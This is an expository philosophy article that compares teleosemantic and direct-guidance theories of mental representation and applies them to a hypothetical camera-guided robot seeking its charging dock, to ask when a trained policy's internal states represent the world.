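# When does a trained agent represent the world? Teleosemantic and direct-guidance criteria

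## What a trained policy is, and what it would be for it to represent

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something, usually outside the system, and can be right or wrong about it. Philosophers have argued for decades about which brain states qualify. The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks trained to act, for example by steering a robot, playing a game or operating a computer. Such a network has internal states that vary with its surroundings and affect what it does next. It is not obvious whether this makes them representations or, if it does, what they represent.

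Two families of theory give competing answers. According to teleosemantic theories, representation depends on a state's history, specifically on what evolution, learning or training selected the state to do. According to direct-guidance accounts, it depends on how the state steers action now, whatever its origin. ("Direct-guidance account" is a descriptive label, not a standard name; the main such theory is Anderson and Rosenberg's "guidance theory of representation".) Sceptics think a good deal of skilled behaviour needs no representation. Others require the structure of the internal states to match the structure of what they stand for, as a map's structure matches a town's.

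### A robot, a dock and a green lamp

In an invented example, a small wheeled robot with a camera operates in one room, and its engineers want it to find its charging dock when its battery runs low. They move the dock between training attempts. A green lamp always stands at the dock and moves with it.

The room and everything in it make up the robot's environment. The state of the environment at a given moment is everything that affects what happens next: where the robot is, which way it faces, where the dock and the lamp are, and how much charge remains. The robot has three actions: turn left, turn right and roll forward. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the robot takes action a in state s. For example, if the robot turns left while facing north, it might end up facing west 95% of the time and still facing north the other 5%, because a wheel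 sometimes slips on the carpet. These probabilities are facts about the room and the wheels, and the robot need not contain any record of them.

The robot doesn't have access to the whole state either. It gets observations, here camera images, which leave out whatever is behind it. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action, or more generally to a probability for each action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the task g and the history h of observations and past actions. A policy that takes the task as an input is goal-conditioned. A robot with such a policy can head from the same spot to the dock or the door, depending on the task. The dock robot has only one task, so g can be omitted.

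### How training shapes a policy

The policies discussed here are neural networks, though a policy could also be a page of handwritten instructions. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, and training means adjusting the weights.

One way to train the network is reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. The engineers write a function that gives, say, one point when the robot touches the dock and nothing otherwise. The network starts by acting more or less at random, and an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights to make actions that tended to precede reward more probable. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward over an attempt, E[Σ r(s, a)], where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

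The other way is to use examples. People drive the robot to the dock by remote control, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions those people took more probable under the network. Formally, it maximises Σ log π(a | h, g) over the recorded examples. This method is usually called behaviour cloning. Zhu points out that nothing in it pushes the policy beyond the demonstrators' skill, and that small mistakes can carry the robot into situations the demonstrators never recorded, where it makes more mistakes.

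The dock robot learns from reward using a "model-free" algorithm, which improves the policy directly from experience. Model-based methods also learn, or start with, a predictor of how the environment responds to actions, and use it to plan.

Both kinds of training, in these plain forms, score only the network's behavior and place no direct requirement on its internal states. A programmer who writes a variable called dock_bearing has decided what it is for, but nobody decides what the units of a trained network are for. If those units have meanings, the meanings must come from something other than a designer's decision.

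Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. Weights stay the same after training ends, but activations change with every camera image.

Suppose the engineers inspect the finished robot and find a unit, U, whose activation is high when green light falls in the left half of the camera image and near zero otherwise. High activation makes the robot turn left. The robot reaches its dock almost every time. Does U represent the lamp, the dock, or nothing?

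### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. One vehicle can have two contents. The printed word "gift", for example, means a present to an English reader and poison to a German one. In the robot, the candidate vehicle is high activation in U, and the candidate contents are roughly "the lamp is on the left" and "the dock is on the left".

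Treating U as a single unit is a simplification, since a realistic U would more likely be a pattern across many units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that the vehicles in trained networks are not generally individual neurons, or even sets of neurons, and that they may be identifiable only after a change of coordinates such as a rotation.

Vehicles are also easier to access than contents. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting an activation pattern from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Compared with a control, the insertion reliably shifted Phi-3's output towards the neighbourhood of the original input. But when Phi-3 went on to generate text freely, that text diverged from the content of the source. The paper therefore claims to have transferred a carrier,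 but makes no claim about what the carrier means to either model.

Misrepresentation occurs when a state's content is false or inaccurate on a given occasion. It figures heavily in this debate, and the reason is easiest to see by starting with a theory that cannot accommodate it.

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, treats this as the least restrictive notion of representation in use. It requires only that the internal state depend statistically on the thing represented. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A notion about this loose works well in machine learning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept it as engineering vocabulary but object to basing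 larger claims on it, such as the claim that big models are converging on the structure of reality.

Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for an object that is on her right. The natural explanation is that her visual system misrepresented the object's position. But her visual states still vary with that position as reliably as anyone else's, so they carry just as much information about it. If representing were only carrying information, we would have no basis for saying that her visual system got anything wrong.

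Information also doesn't single out one content. In training, U's activity correlates with green light, the lamp, the dock, and a certain pattern of pixel values in the camera, so it carries information about all of them. Landau and Keren describe the same difficulty for a brain state caused by dogs. The dog, the light it reflects, and the image on the retina are all on the causal path to that state, so causation alone doesn't determine which of them the state represents.

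Tightening the causal link makes matters worse, because it makes misrepresentation impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes what it calls the crude causal theory, on which a state represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes it. Suppose Joan has a type of belief that cats usually cause, and one day a small fox causes it. We would ordinarily say she has mistaken a fox for a cat. On the crude theory, though, cats are not the only cause, so the content cannot be "there is a cat". It has to be something like "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. The same would happen with any other mistake, since its cause would become part of the belief's content. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, people call this the disjunction problem.

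A theory that leaves no room for error usually gets the contents wrong too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explaining what fixes content and explaining how error is possible are not separate tasks. Many philosophers go further and treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing anything. The belief that today is sunny, for example, must be false when the day is not sunny, so a state that could never be false in this way would not be that belief.

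The same test applies to the dock robot. One evening someone moves the lamp across the room to a bookcase. Green light appears on the left, U becomes active, and the robot turns left and drives to the bookcase, where its battery runs out. If U represents that the dock is on the left, U was false. If U represents that the lamp is on the left, U was accurate, and the fault lies in a policy that heads for lamps. If U represents nothing, it was neither accurate nor false, and a mechanism that worked in one layout failed in another. The robot's path is the same on all three descriptions, so the path alone does not show which of them is correct.

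### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions. The status question is what makes a state representational at all, and the content question is what gives it its particular content. Philosophers have tended to concentrate on the content question, which makes sense for human beliefs because hardly anyone in that debate doubts that beliefs are about something. For a unit in a robot, the status question is still open, and answering it does not necessarily settle the content question. Someone might be persuaded that U represents something because the robot uses it systematically, but still have no principled way to decide whether it represents the lamp or the dock.

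A further question is whether the system has a world model, a term used for two different things. It can mean an encoding of the environment's present state or a predictor of how the environment will change given an action. In the dock robot, the encoding could be a set of activations standing for "dock two metres away, 30 degrees to the left". Given that encoding and the action "turn 30 degrees left", the predictor would return "dock two metres away, straight ahead". It would return a different result for "turn 30 degrees right". Only the predictor supports comparisons between actions the robot has not taken. The survey *World Models* (2026) illustrates this ability with the question "What would happen if I turned left instead of right?"

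Researchers differ on whether to call the predictor, the encoding or both a "world model". *General agents contain world models* (2025) reserves the term for the predictor, and defines a world model as any approximation of the environment's transition function, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use it for the encoding. Their opening example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network tracks the machine's position on a simplified floor plan of the living room, and they explicitly leave the effects of actions to future work. In *Physical AI* (2026), a world model has both parts, and Zhu adopts a definition broad enough to cover either. Two papers can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

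The clearest fix is to call the encoding a state representation and keep "world model" for the predictor. The vacuum cleaner's floor plan is then a state representation. U is at most a state representation too, because it might encode where something is now but doesn't encode what would happen after a turn. Showing that U represents the dock would therefore not settle whether the robot has a world model. Model-free training does not require one, though one could still form.

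### Why the answer matters for agency

Much of the interest in these questions comes from claims that AI systems are agents with beliefs and goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out a representationalist view, on which believing or desiring something means having an internal vehicle with that content and the right causal powers. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) similarly describes intentional agency as having states that represent what is, what ought to be and what to do, and that work together to turn perception into behaviour. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems trained by reward meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons. Some philosophers think that some such kind of agency would be enough for moral status, meaning that the system would matter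 morally for its own sake, even if it were not conscious. One argument is that a being with desires can have them frustrated whether or not it feels anything. This is a minority position, and Dung reports in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that the dominant view ties moral status to sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Accounts of agency also differ over whether it requires internal representations. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, contrasts realists, who require them, with instrumentalists, who hold that representing a goal consists in displaying a certain pattern of behaviour. An instrumentalist could therefore decide whether the dock robot is an agent from its behaviour alone, while a realist would first have to know whether states like U represent anything.

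## Teleosemantics: what a state represents depends on what it was selected to do

On the crude causal theory, a state represents anything that triggers it, so no trigger can be the wrong one. Teleosemantics takes its standard of correctness from biology. A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, which is why a doctor can call it defective and not just unusual. If an internal state also has a function, it can fail to perform that function, and on a teleosemantic theory this makes error possible.

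### Functions that come from a history

Teleosemanticists usually explain functions with an "etiological" theory, which defines a thing's function by its causal history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Karen Neander's definition for physiology. Roughly, the proper function of a part is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that part. By this definition, pumping blood is a function of the heart, but thumping is a side effect because it didn't help those ancestors pass on their genes.

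A part can have a function it rarely performs. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all of them die without doing so. A part can even have a function it cannot perform, as when damage stops someone's pineal gland from secreting melatonin. Ruth Millikan, who developed the most influential version of teleosemantics, writes that her definition of proper function "looks to history rather than merely to present properties or dispositions".

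The main rival is the systemic theory, which identifies a part's function with its contribution to what the whole system does. Etiological theorists object that this can't adequately explain malfunction, since a broken part may contribute nothing. Etiological theorists also disagree about how far back in the history of selection to look. Penguins' ancestors had forelimbs selected for flight, but a flipper isn't for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection. Several also allow learning within one lifetime to confer functions.

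### Millikan's account, step by step

Millikan models all representation on signals that pass from a producer to a consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive. The slapping beaver is the producer, and the diving beavers are the consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer could be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system. The consumer has to react to the signal but doesn't have to understand anything. Natural selection or learning must have shaped the producer and consumer to work together.

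The slap's meaning depends on the function of the response, diving, which is to get beavers away from danger. Beavers still dive at a slap because some past dives did this. Dives when there was no danger only wasted energy.

Millikan calls an explanation of how the successful dives succeeded a Normal explanation. She capitalizes the word to distinguish it from "normal" in the statistical sense, since the explanation concerns how the response worked on the occasions that kept it in the population, even if those were few. Any explanation of how diving saved a beaver has to mention that there was danger near the place and time of the slap. That condition is the slap's content, so a slap means that there is danger here, now, and it is false if there is none.

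A single rule maps every slap at place l and time t onto danger at l and t. The honeybee's waggle dance has a richer rule, because the direction and length of the dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. In an illustration from Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun.

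Many other conditions had to hold, such as ordinary gravity. Millikan excludes these from the content by using the least detailed explanation of the specific behaviour that a given signal prompts. Bees that flew 400 metres towards the sun found food because there was nectar there, whereas gravity was the same whichever dance they had watched.

In Papineau's general version, suppose a consumer whose biological purpose is to bring about an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that will ensure that B brings about E. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up at an eagle call. Even if clouds and aeroplanes prompt most eagle calls, as Papineau supposes for the sake of argument, the call still means "eagle", because looking up helps a monkey only when there is an eagle.

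### Past success, not present behaviour

Past action is essential to content in this account. The content of a slap depends on the conditions in which diving benefited earlier beavers. A slap still means danger to a beaver too badly injured to dive, even though it no longer changes what that beaver does. A healthy beaver that dives at a false alarm moves exactly as it would in a real emergency, but the slap is still false. Because functions and contents depend on history, a perfect duplicate of an animal would have neither if the duplicate had formed by chance, which many people find hard to accept.

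A state can be false even when the behaviour it causes succeeds. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and drinks. Its belief was still false, because the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to the presence of water in the stream.

Theories known as success semantics also tie content to the conditions under which actions succeed, but they take an agent's ends as given and require no biological history. Papineau grants that content can be tied to success without appealing to history, but argues that history also explains why the representational system exists. His opponents reply that we can use representations to explain what an animal does without explaining where the representations came from.

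Millikan's method also applies to much simpler organisms. Some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which respond to the Earth's magnetic field and steer the bacteria down into oxygen-poor sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The consumer is whatever propels the bacterium in the direction the magnetosome points. Ancestral bacteria survived because there was less oxygen in that direction, and magnetic north as such did them no good. So the magnetosome represents the direction of oxygen-free conditions, and it misrepresents that direction when the bar magnet deflects it.

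DeLancey points out in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that the oxygen does not cause the magnetosome to point where it does. On Millikan's theory, then, a state can represent something that did not help cause it. Much of the disagreement among teleosemanticists is about whether to allow this.

### Dretske: functions that come from learning

Fred Dretske raised the same bacterium as a problem for his own theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with a strict notion of indication, in which a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and has a probability of 1 given the state and suitable background circumstances. This leaves no room for error, so he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

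The magnetosome's function is unclear, however, because it indicated oxygen-free sediment by indicating local magnetic north, and selection favoured both. If its function is to indicate local magnetic north, it works correctly next to the bar magnet, so there is no error. The same difficulty arises for any state that tracks something at a distance, such as a visual state that carries information about a chair only through the light the chair reflects.

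Dretske answered that if an animal can keep learning new cues for the same thing, there is no fixed list of cues that its internal state could stand for rather than the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually fixed. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content, but he still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

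Shea illustrates Dretske's view with an animal that has a peanut on its right while a light is on. The animal reaches right, gets the peanut, and becomes more likely to reach right the next time the light comes on. The state that registers the light comes to control the reach because it indicated a peanut on the right, so it now represents a peanut on the right. If the light later comes on with no peanut there, the state is false. According to the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske requires that learning recruit a state both to indicate something and to cause a movement.

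Because indication requires a probability of 1, the state can't occur without the thing it indicates during recruitment, yet it must be capable of error afterwards. Fodor doubted that states meet both conditions often enough to support a theory of content.

### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander kept Dretske's focus on how a state comes about, but explained it in terms of causes. A sensory system has a "response function" if selection favoured it for reacting to a certain cause by going into a certain state. Her analysis of sensory content has two main conditions. A state R in a sensory system represents C if:

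1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. where selection also favoured producing R in response to something nearer the senses, such as light reflected from C, it did so because responding to the light was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second condition is her solution to the problem of the chair. Critics have questioned whether it fits the basic idea of a response function.

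The standard test case is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. On Millikan's account, the frog's visual state means that there is frog food at a certain place, because the tongue-flick helped ancestral frogs only when it caught food. Neander argues instead that the state means that something small, dark and moving is there, because the frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutritional value and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that the system never had.

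So a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made no visual mistake. Neander still allows for mistakes in other cases. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand, and its visual state is then false. She also argues that the contents she assigns are the ones vision science needs, because in mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents an object's surface features before any deeper properties that matter for survival.

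### Shea: success at a task

Shea calls teleosemantics a good basis for explaining animal signals but sees two obstacles to extending the standard version to brains. One is that it is hard to find a consumer, a separate part that takes in representations and produces behaviour, because neural circuits have so many forward, backward and sideways connections.

The other obstacle is learning. Millikan holds that a newly learned state can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. Suppose evolution gave infants a mechanism for re-identifying people by their faces. When baby Zeb learns his father Abe's face, the new state derives the function of tracking Abe. But much learning comes from general-purpose mechanisms. If you learn the call of a loon, the general function of finding patterns in sound does not determine whether the new state should track loons, one particular loon, or a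 pattern of sound waves. Roloff replies in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that such criticisms misunderstand Millikan, and that derived functions do cover novel contents. Millikan also holds that some learning, such as learning from reward, is a selection process that creates functions directly.

Shea's own theory starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that have been stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Closing its flowers is not a robust outcome for a plant that does so only when the temperature changes, but it is minimally robust if the plant also closes them when the light changes. An outcome is stabilised if the system produces it now partly because of the effects of producing it before. This can happen through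 natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because the outcome has helped the individual organism to survive. Shea also lets deliberate design take the place of stabilisation.

The explanation of how the system performs its task then determines what its internal states represent. The system can exploit relations between these states and the world, often correlations and sometimes structural correspondences like that between a map and a town. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains how the system brought about the outcome, without appeal to some further condition. The account doesn't require a consumer. Critics say that it counts too many states as representations, or that the boundary it draws has no explanatory importance.

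### The lamp, the dock and unit U

Suppose that training gives the dock robot's parts functions in the way that learning is meant to for animals. This assumption is disputable, but making it shows how much the theories differ.

For a consumer-based theory like Millikan's, the consumer is whatever mechanism between U and the wheels turns the robot left when U is active. During training, turning left led to a reward when the dock was on the left. The green lamp was there too, but turning toward a lamp without a dock would have brought no reward. So U means that the dock is on the left.

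On a producer-based theory like Neander's, what U represents depends on what the part of the network between the camera and U was selected to respond to. That part responds to green light. If someone fitted a red bulb, U would stay near zero even with the dock in full view. Training cannot have favoured a sensitivity to docks that the network never had, so U means that there is a green light on the left. The pixels in the camera image also cause U's activity, but Neander's second condition excludes them as what U represents, because the network responded to the lamp by responding to the pixels.

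On the evening when someone has moved the lamp to the bookcase, the consumer-based content is false and the producer-based content is true. The verdicts are reversed if the lamp is off, a camera fault registers green on the left, and the dock happens to be there. The robot turns and finds the dock, and U's consumer-based content is true by accident, while its producer-based content is false.

Shea's theory leads to the same conclusion as Millikan's here. Reaching the dock is a robust outcome, since the robot does it from many starting points, and learning from feedback has stabilised that outcome. U's correlation with the position of the dock directly explains how turning left achieves the outcome. Its correlation with the lamp helps to explain this only because the lamp stood at the dock. On Dretske's theory, U presents the same problem as the bacterium. Throughout training, U indicated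 the lamp and the dock equally well, so its function could be to indicate either.

### Fly, food or small dark thing?

Results like these lead some philosophers to conclude that functions can't determine content. Fodor argued for this using a frog in an unrealistic habitat where the flies and the small, dark, moving things are exactly the same objects. It is then equally correct to say that the frog's detector has the function of detecting flies or that it has the function of detecting small, dark, moving things, so the content depends on which description we choose.

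A problem remains even without the unrealistic assumption, because selection favours whole chains of effects. The detector's response to small dark things helped the frog catch insects, which filled its stomach, which put nutrients in its blood, which helped it reproduce. If content is the condition for success, why doesn't the state mean "stomach filler", or even "reproduction enhancer"?

Papineau answers with the idea of a specific function, which he takes from Neander. The heart pumps blood, and the circulating blood delivers oxygen, but if the blood carries no oxygen, the fault may lie with the lungs. The heart's specific function is pumping, because that is the only effect in the chain that depends on the heart alone. Similarly, the system that aims the frog's tongue has the specific function of catching flying insects. If the frog catches an insect but fails to swallow it, some other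 system is at fault. So the frog's state means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction. The robot's chain is similar. It turns, arrives at the dock, touches it, earns a point, and keeps the weights that earned the point. Arriving at the dock is arguably the steering part's own contribution, which supports reading the robot's state as "the dock is on the left" rather than "there is a point to be had on the left".

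This is a good reply to the claim that functions leave content largely undetermined. Each theory gives an answer for the frog, but the answers differ: frog food for Millikan, a flying insect for Papineau, and something small, dark and moving for Neander. Papineau thinks Neander wrongly assumes that nothing in a healthy animal can malfunction just because its surroundings are unhelpful. Others accept some indeterminacy. Bergman, for instance, compares the indeterminacy in the frog's case to ordinary vagueness and argues that it need not extend to human beliefs.

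Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu challenges the consumer-based answer. The kimu are simple creatures whose only predators, the snorf, hunt them in a valley at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu sensitive to red and inclined to approach it. These kimu climb a hill towards the red sunrise each morning and escape the snorf, so the mutation spreads. On a consumer-based theory, the state that red things cause in a kimu means "no snorf here". Pietroski doesn't find this credible, because a kimu might never have met a snorf and would walk up to a red flag planted in a crowd of them.

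Papineau replies that our intuition depends on imagining that the kimu has a general-purpose visual system. If the kimu also used the state to find apples or avoid blood, the state would represent whatever condition secured all those ends, which could well be redness. But if the state only ever gets kimus away from predators, he sees nothing odd in saying that it represents predators. This reply seems reasonable. Applied to the robot, it favours "dock", because U has only one use. If the engineers had also trained the robot to use U to switch off lamps, the argument for "lamp" would be much stronger.

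Consumer-based theories also risk making contents too specific. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from any fly if a crow is about to eat the frog, so the content might have to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system could have the function of mapping onto that condition only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about it, and it isn't. This answer makes content depend partly on the producer again, but it still allows the content "dock", because green light carried information about the dock during training. Withrington goes further and requires, for animal signals, that the thing represented be one of the signal's causes. If the same requirement applied to the robot, it would count against "dock", because the dock itself has no effect on U.

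### Does a function make a state true or false?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a more basic objection. They accept that selection can give an internal state the function of tracking something, and that the state can perform this function badly, but they deny that this makes the state true or false. A state might have the function of guiding an animal's responses to certain things without having the function of representing things as being a certain way. They call the problem of getting from the first function to the second the Hard Problem of Content.

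Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, use the example of a car whose headlights come on when it gets dark. A signal inside the car tracks the light level and can go wrong. We can explain how the signal works by saying that it correlates with darkness and that the car's designers put it there to do so. According to the objection, teleosemantics provides only this kind of explanation, and a state that is supposed to correlate with something does not thereby have a truth condition.

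Mann and Pain concede that Dretske's and Neander's theories may be open to this charge, since both can reasonably be read as adding a function to a natural correlation. They argue that Millikan's theory differs. Smoke correlates with fire whether or not anyone uses it, and although people can misread smoke, the smoke itself is never false. A signal in Millikan's sense exists because a producer and a consumer have adapted to each other, and this adaptation determines which state of affairs the signal is supposed to match. The signal is false if that state of affairs does not obtain. A frog that snaps at a shadow catches nothing because its visual state is false.

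An example from John Haugeland tests the reply. Most poisonous butterflies are yellow, and some birds have a detector that makes them avoid yellow butterflies. A rare pattern of red and green stripes also sets off the detector, though butterflies with that pattern are generally edible. Haugeland says we can't accuse the whole species of mistaking stripes for yellow, because the detector works this way in every healthy bird. A consumer-based theorist can agree and deny that the detector's state means "yellow". Avoiding a butterfly helped the birds' ancestors when the butterfly was poisonous. If the state means "poisonous", even a healthy bird is in error when it avoids an edible striped butterfly.

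Hutto and Myin also require a genuine representation to present its object in a particular way, as when someone thinks of a woman as the mayor without realising that she is also his neighbour. Selection can't provide this, because catching a fly and catching a small dark thing that is a fly are the same event. Mann and Pain answer that a theory of content doesn't need to provide it. Millikan explains how people can encounter the same thing twice without recognising it, and her explanation doesn't rely on ways of presenting an object.

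Without that second requirement, it is hard to say what the two sides disagree about, and Mann and Pain suspect that the dispute would be merely verbal. Hutto and Myin accept the selected mechanism and the mapping between signals and the world, and they agree that success depends on the mapping, but they call the result "Ur-intentionality" rather than content. If training gives U a function of the kind Millikan describes, both sides could agree that U was supposed to correspond to the dock's position and did not on the evening of the bookcase, but they would differ over whether to call U false.

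## Direct-guidance accounts: what a state represents depends on how it steers action now

On Millikan's theory, a beaver's tail-slap means danger because diving in response to it helped earlier beavers escape danger. Defenders of the guidance theory agree with her that internal states get their content from how an animal uses them, but they consider only current use. Rosenberg and Anderson (2004), in *A Brief Introduction to the Guidance Theory of Representation*, complain that causal theories of representation are too "input focused", concentrating on how the environment affects an organism and neglecting what the organism then does. On their own view, something is a representation because it guides action.

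Anderson, in *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, imagines a frog whose brain goes into one state when it sees a gnat and another when it sees a moth. If the frog uses only the part of each state that specifies where the prey is, and strikes in the same way at both, he says that both states mean "gnat or moth", because the frog makes no use of the difference between the insects. If it did nothing with either state, neither would represent anything for it. The same would apply to a trained network. If the dock robot's activations differed between carpet and floorboards, but the difference never affected what the robot did, the robot would not represent the flooring.

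### The definition, term by term

A token T represents an entity E for a subject S in circumstances C if and only if S standardly uses T to guide its actions with respect to E in C. A token is an occurrence of an internal state, such as one episode of high activation in U. An entity can be an object, a property, a state of affairs or a number. The remaining terms also have technical meanings, and a trained policy satisfies some of them more easily than others.

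A token guides a subject when the subject can use the token's features to choose between actions, or between ways of carrying one out. The features must therefore be available to the subject's motor systems and its "rational control processes". U's activation is available to later units, and whether the robot turns left depends on it. The engineers could confirm this by forcing U high and watching the wheels. It is less clear whether a small network has rational control processes. But Rosenberg and Anderson's requirement can't be very demanding, because one of their main examples is an ordinary computer sending a document to a printer.

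A subject "standardly uses" a token in some way if it has an enduring conscious preference or conditioned reflex to use it that way. The dock robot presumably has no conscious preferences, but it does have something like a conditioned reflex, since rewards gave it a lasting tendency to turn left when U is high. However, if a conditioned reflex must literally be produced by conditioning, this clause would make representation depend on a history of learning, which the theory is supposed to avoid. The printer example suggests a looser reading, because nobody conditioned the computer. If any stable disposition is enough, trained policies easily meet the condition.

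A movement counts as an action only if perceptual or cognitive feedback controls it in a way that can effectively change the organism or the world. The dock robot acts in this sense because it takes a new image after each movement and uses it to choose the next one. A policy that took one photograph and then issued a complete list of wheel commands arguably would not. Some mental processes also count as actions, but only if things like attention, short-term memory and practised learning can modify them. The robot probably performs only bodily actions.

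The phrase "with respect to" is what connects a token to one thing in the world and not another. A bodily action can be with respect to E in two ways:

1. E is the focus of the change or control that the subject is trying to achieve.
2. An "assumption of information" about E is a motivating reason for taking this action instead of one that does not involve E.

In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Gładziejewski summarizes the theory as requiring focus, assumption and motivating reason together. The 2004 definition joins the two routes with "or", which makes it much easier to satisfy.

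The focus of an action is what the subject ultimately monitors through feedback. An engineer who watches a gauge is monitoring the pressure in an engine, so the pressure is the focus and the needle is only an indicator. The subject doesn't need a causal connection to the focus. Someone who watches a clock is monitoring the time of day, although the time of day doesn't move the hands.

The printer example explains what an assumption of information is. To send a document to the right printer, a computer reads a string of characters from its disk. It processes the string as if it held information about a printer, although nothing else in the computer records that it does. Rosenberg and Anderson locate the assumption in this built-in way of working. Even if a random number generator had put the string there, the string would still represent the printer if it happened to direct the document correctly.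 A network can make assumptions in this sense too, because its later layers respond to U in a particular way.

"Motivating reason" is harder to define. Rosenberg and Anderson require an account of it that also applies to things with no representations. They say that a plant's motivating reason for turning toward the sun is to get more light for photosynthesis. A motivating reason also doesn't have to be a cause, since a child may go to bed early on Christmas Eve so that Santa Claus will bring presents. They link the idea to rational interpretation, which is roughly the practice of making sense of what a system does by its reasons, but they take no position on the standards for doing this.

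### What the dock robot monitors

The dock robot has only a camera. As it approaches the green light, it keeps correcting its course by the light's position in the image. It gets no feedback about the dock itself, and if someone moved the lamp, it would follow the lamp. So the focus of its turning seems to be the lamp, or perhaps just the green light.

The gauge is an indicator for the engineer because she uses it to keep track of the engine. If the needle stayed still while the engine shook itself apart, she would stop trusting the needle. Nothing in the robot could lead it to stop relying on the light, so the comparison with the gauge does not show that the light is only an indicator and the dock is the real focus.

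Now suppose the engineers add a sensor for charging current and train a policy that uses it. When this robot reaches a green light and receives no current, it backs away and looks for another. It is monitoring whether it has docked, and it treats the light as a fallible sign of the dock. On the guidance theory, U now plausibly represents that the dock is on the left, even if the unit and its effect on the wheels are the same as before. What U represents therefore can't be determined by examining U alone, which fits Rosenberg and Anderson's remark that responsibility for content is distributed between a token and the mechanism that decodes it.

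The camera-only robot might still qualify as representing the dock by the other route, if an assumption of information about the dock is a motivating reason for its left turns. That depends on what gives a robot motivating reasons, which is the weakest part of the theory.

### Error as failed action

On this account, a representation is in error for an action if it would cause the action to fail. Anderson gives the example of pouring boiling water onto a closed coffee pot that he believes is open, so that the water spills all over the counter. His internal state still represents the pot, because he standardly uses that state to deal with the pot. It is in error because it led him to act in a way that would work only if the pot were open.

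So error is relative to an action, and the same representation might work well for picking up the pot. Rosenberg and Anderson call a representation in error without qualification if most of the actions it would guide in the circumstances would fail because of it (in their word, such actions "dominate"). A representation can therefore be in error even if the subject never acts on it, because the definition includes actions it would guide.

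The main definition covers representing an entity, such as a pot, but the definition of error requires a token to represent that the entity has some property, such as being open. An example in Anderson and Chemero's *Affordances and Intentionality* (2009) suggests how to fill this gap. The last four characters of the computer's string cause it to command the printer to staple the pages, but the printer has no stapler. We might casually say that the string represents the printer as having one. They explain that, on the guidance theory, the error lies in guiding actions that fail because of that guidance, not in describing the printer inaccurately. The natural extension is to let the property be whatever property the entity must have for the guided action to succeed. This makes the theory look a lot like success semantics, with the focus determining which entity the success conditions are about.

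### Bickhard and errors that a system can detect

Anderson claims that his account has an advantage over Millikan's because, on his account, a system can detect its own errors by noticing that its actions have failed. The requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors comes from Mark Bickhard, whose interactivism is the other main attempt to base content on present action. Bickhard argues in *Interaction and Representation* that a state can represent something for a system only if it can be in error for that system, and not just for an outside observer. A frog knows nothing about its evolutionary history, so it cannot discover that a "fly" was a pebble by comparing that history with its present state.

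Bickhard's account starts with choice. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue, but if it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it will probably do better to jump into the water. To choose, it needs an internal indication of which interactions are available that is separate from starting one, and an indication of how each is likely to turn out. If these indications were representations, the theory would be circular. Bickhard therefore treats the indication of an interaction as a pointer to the subsystem that would carry it out. The indicated outcome is one of the system's own later internal states, not an event in the outside world. After the tongue-flick, the frog either enters the indicated state or doesn't, and this difference can affect what it does next without being represented.

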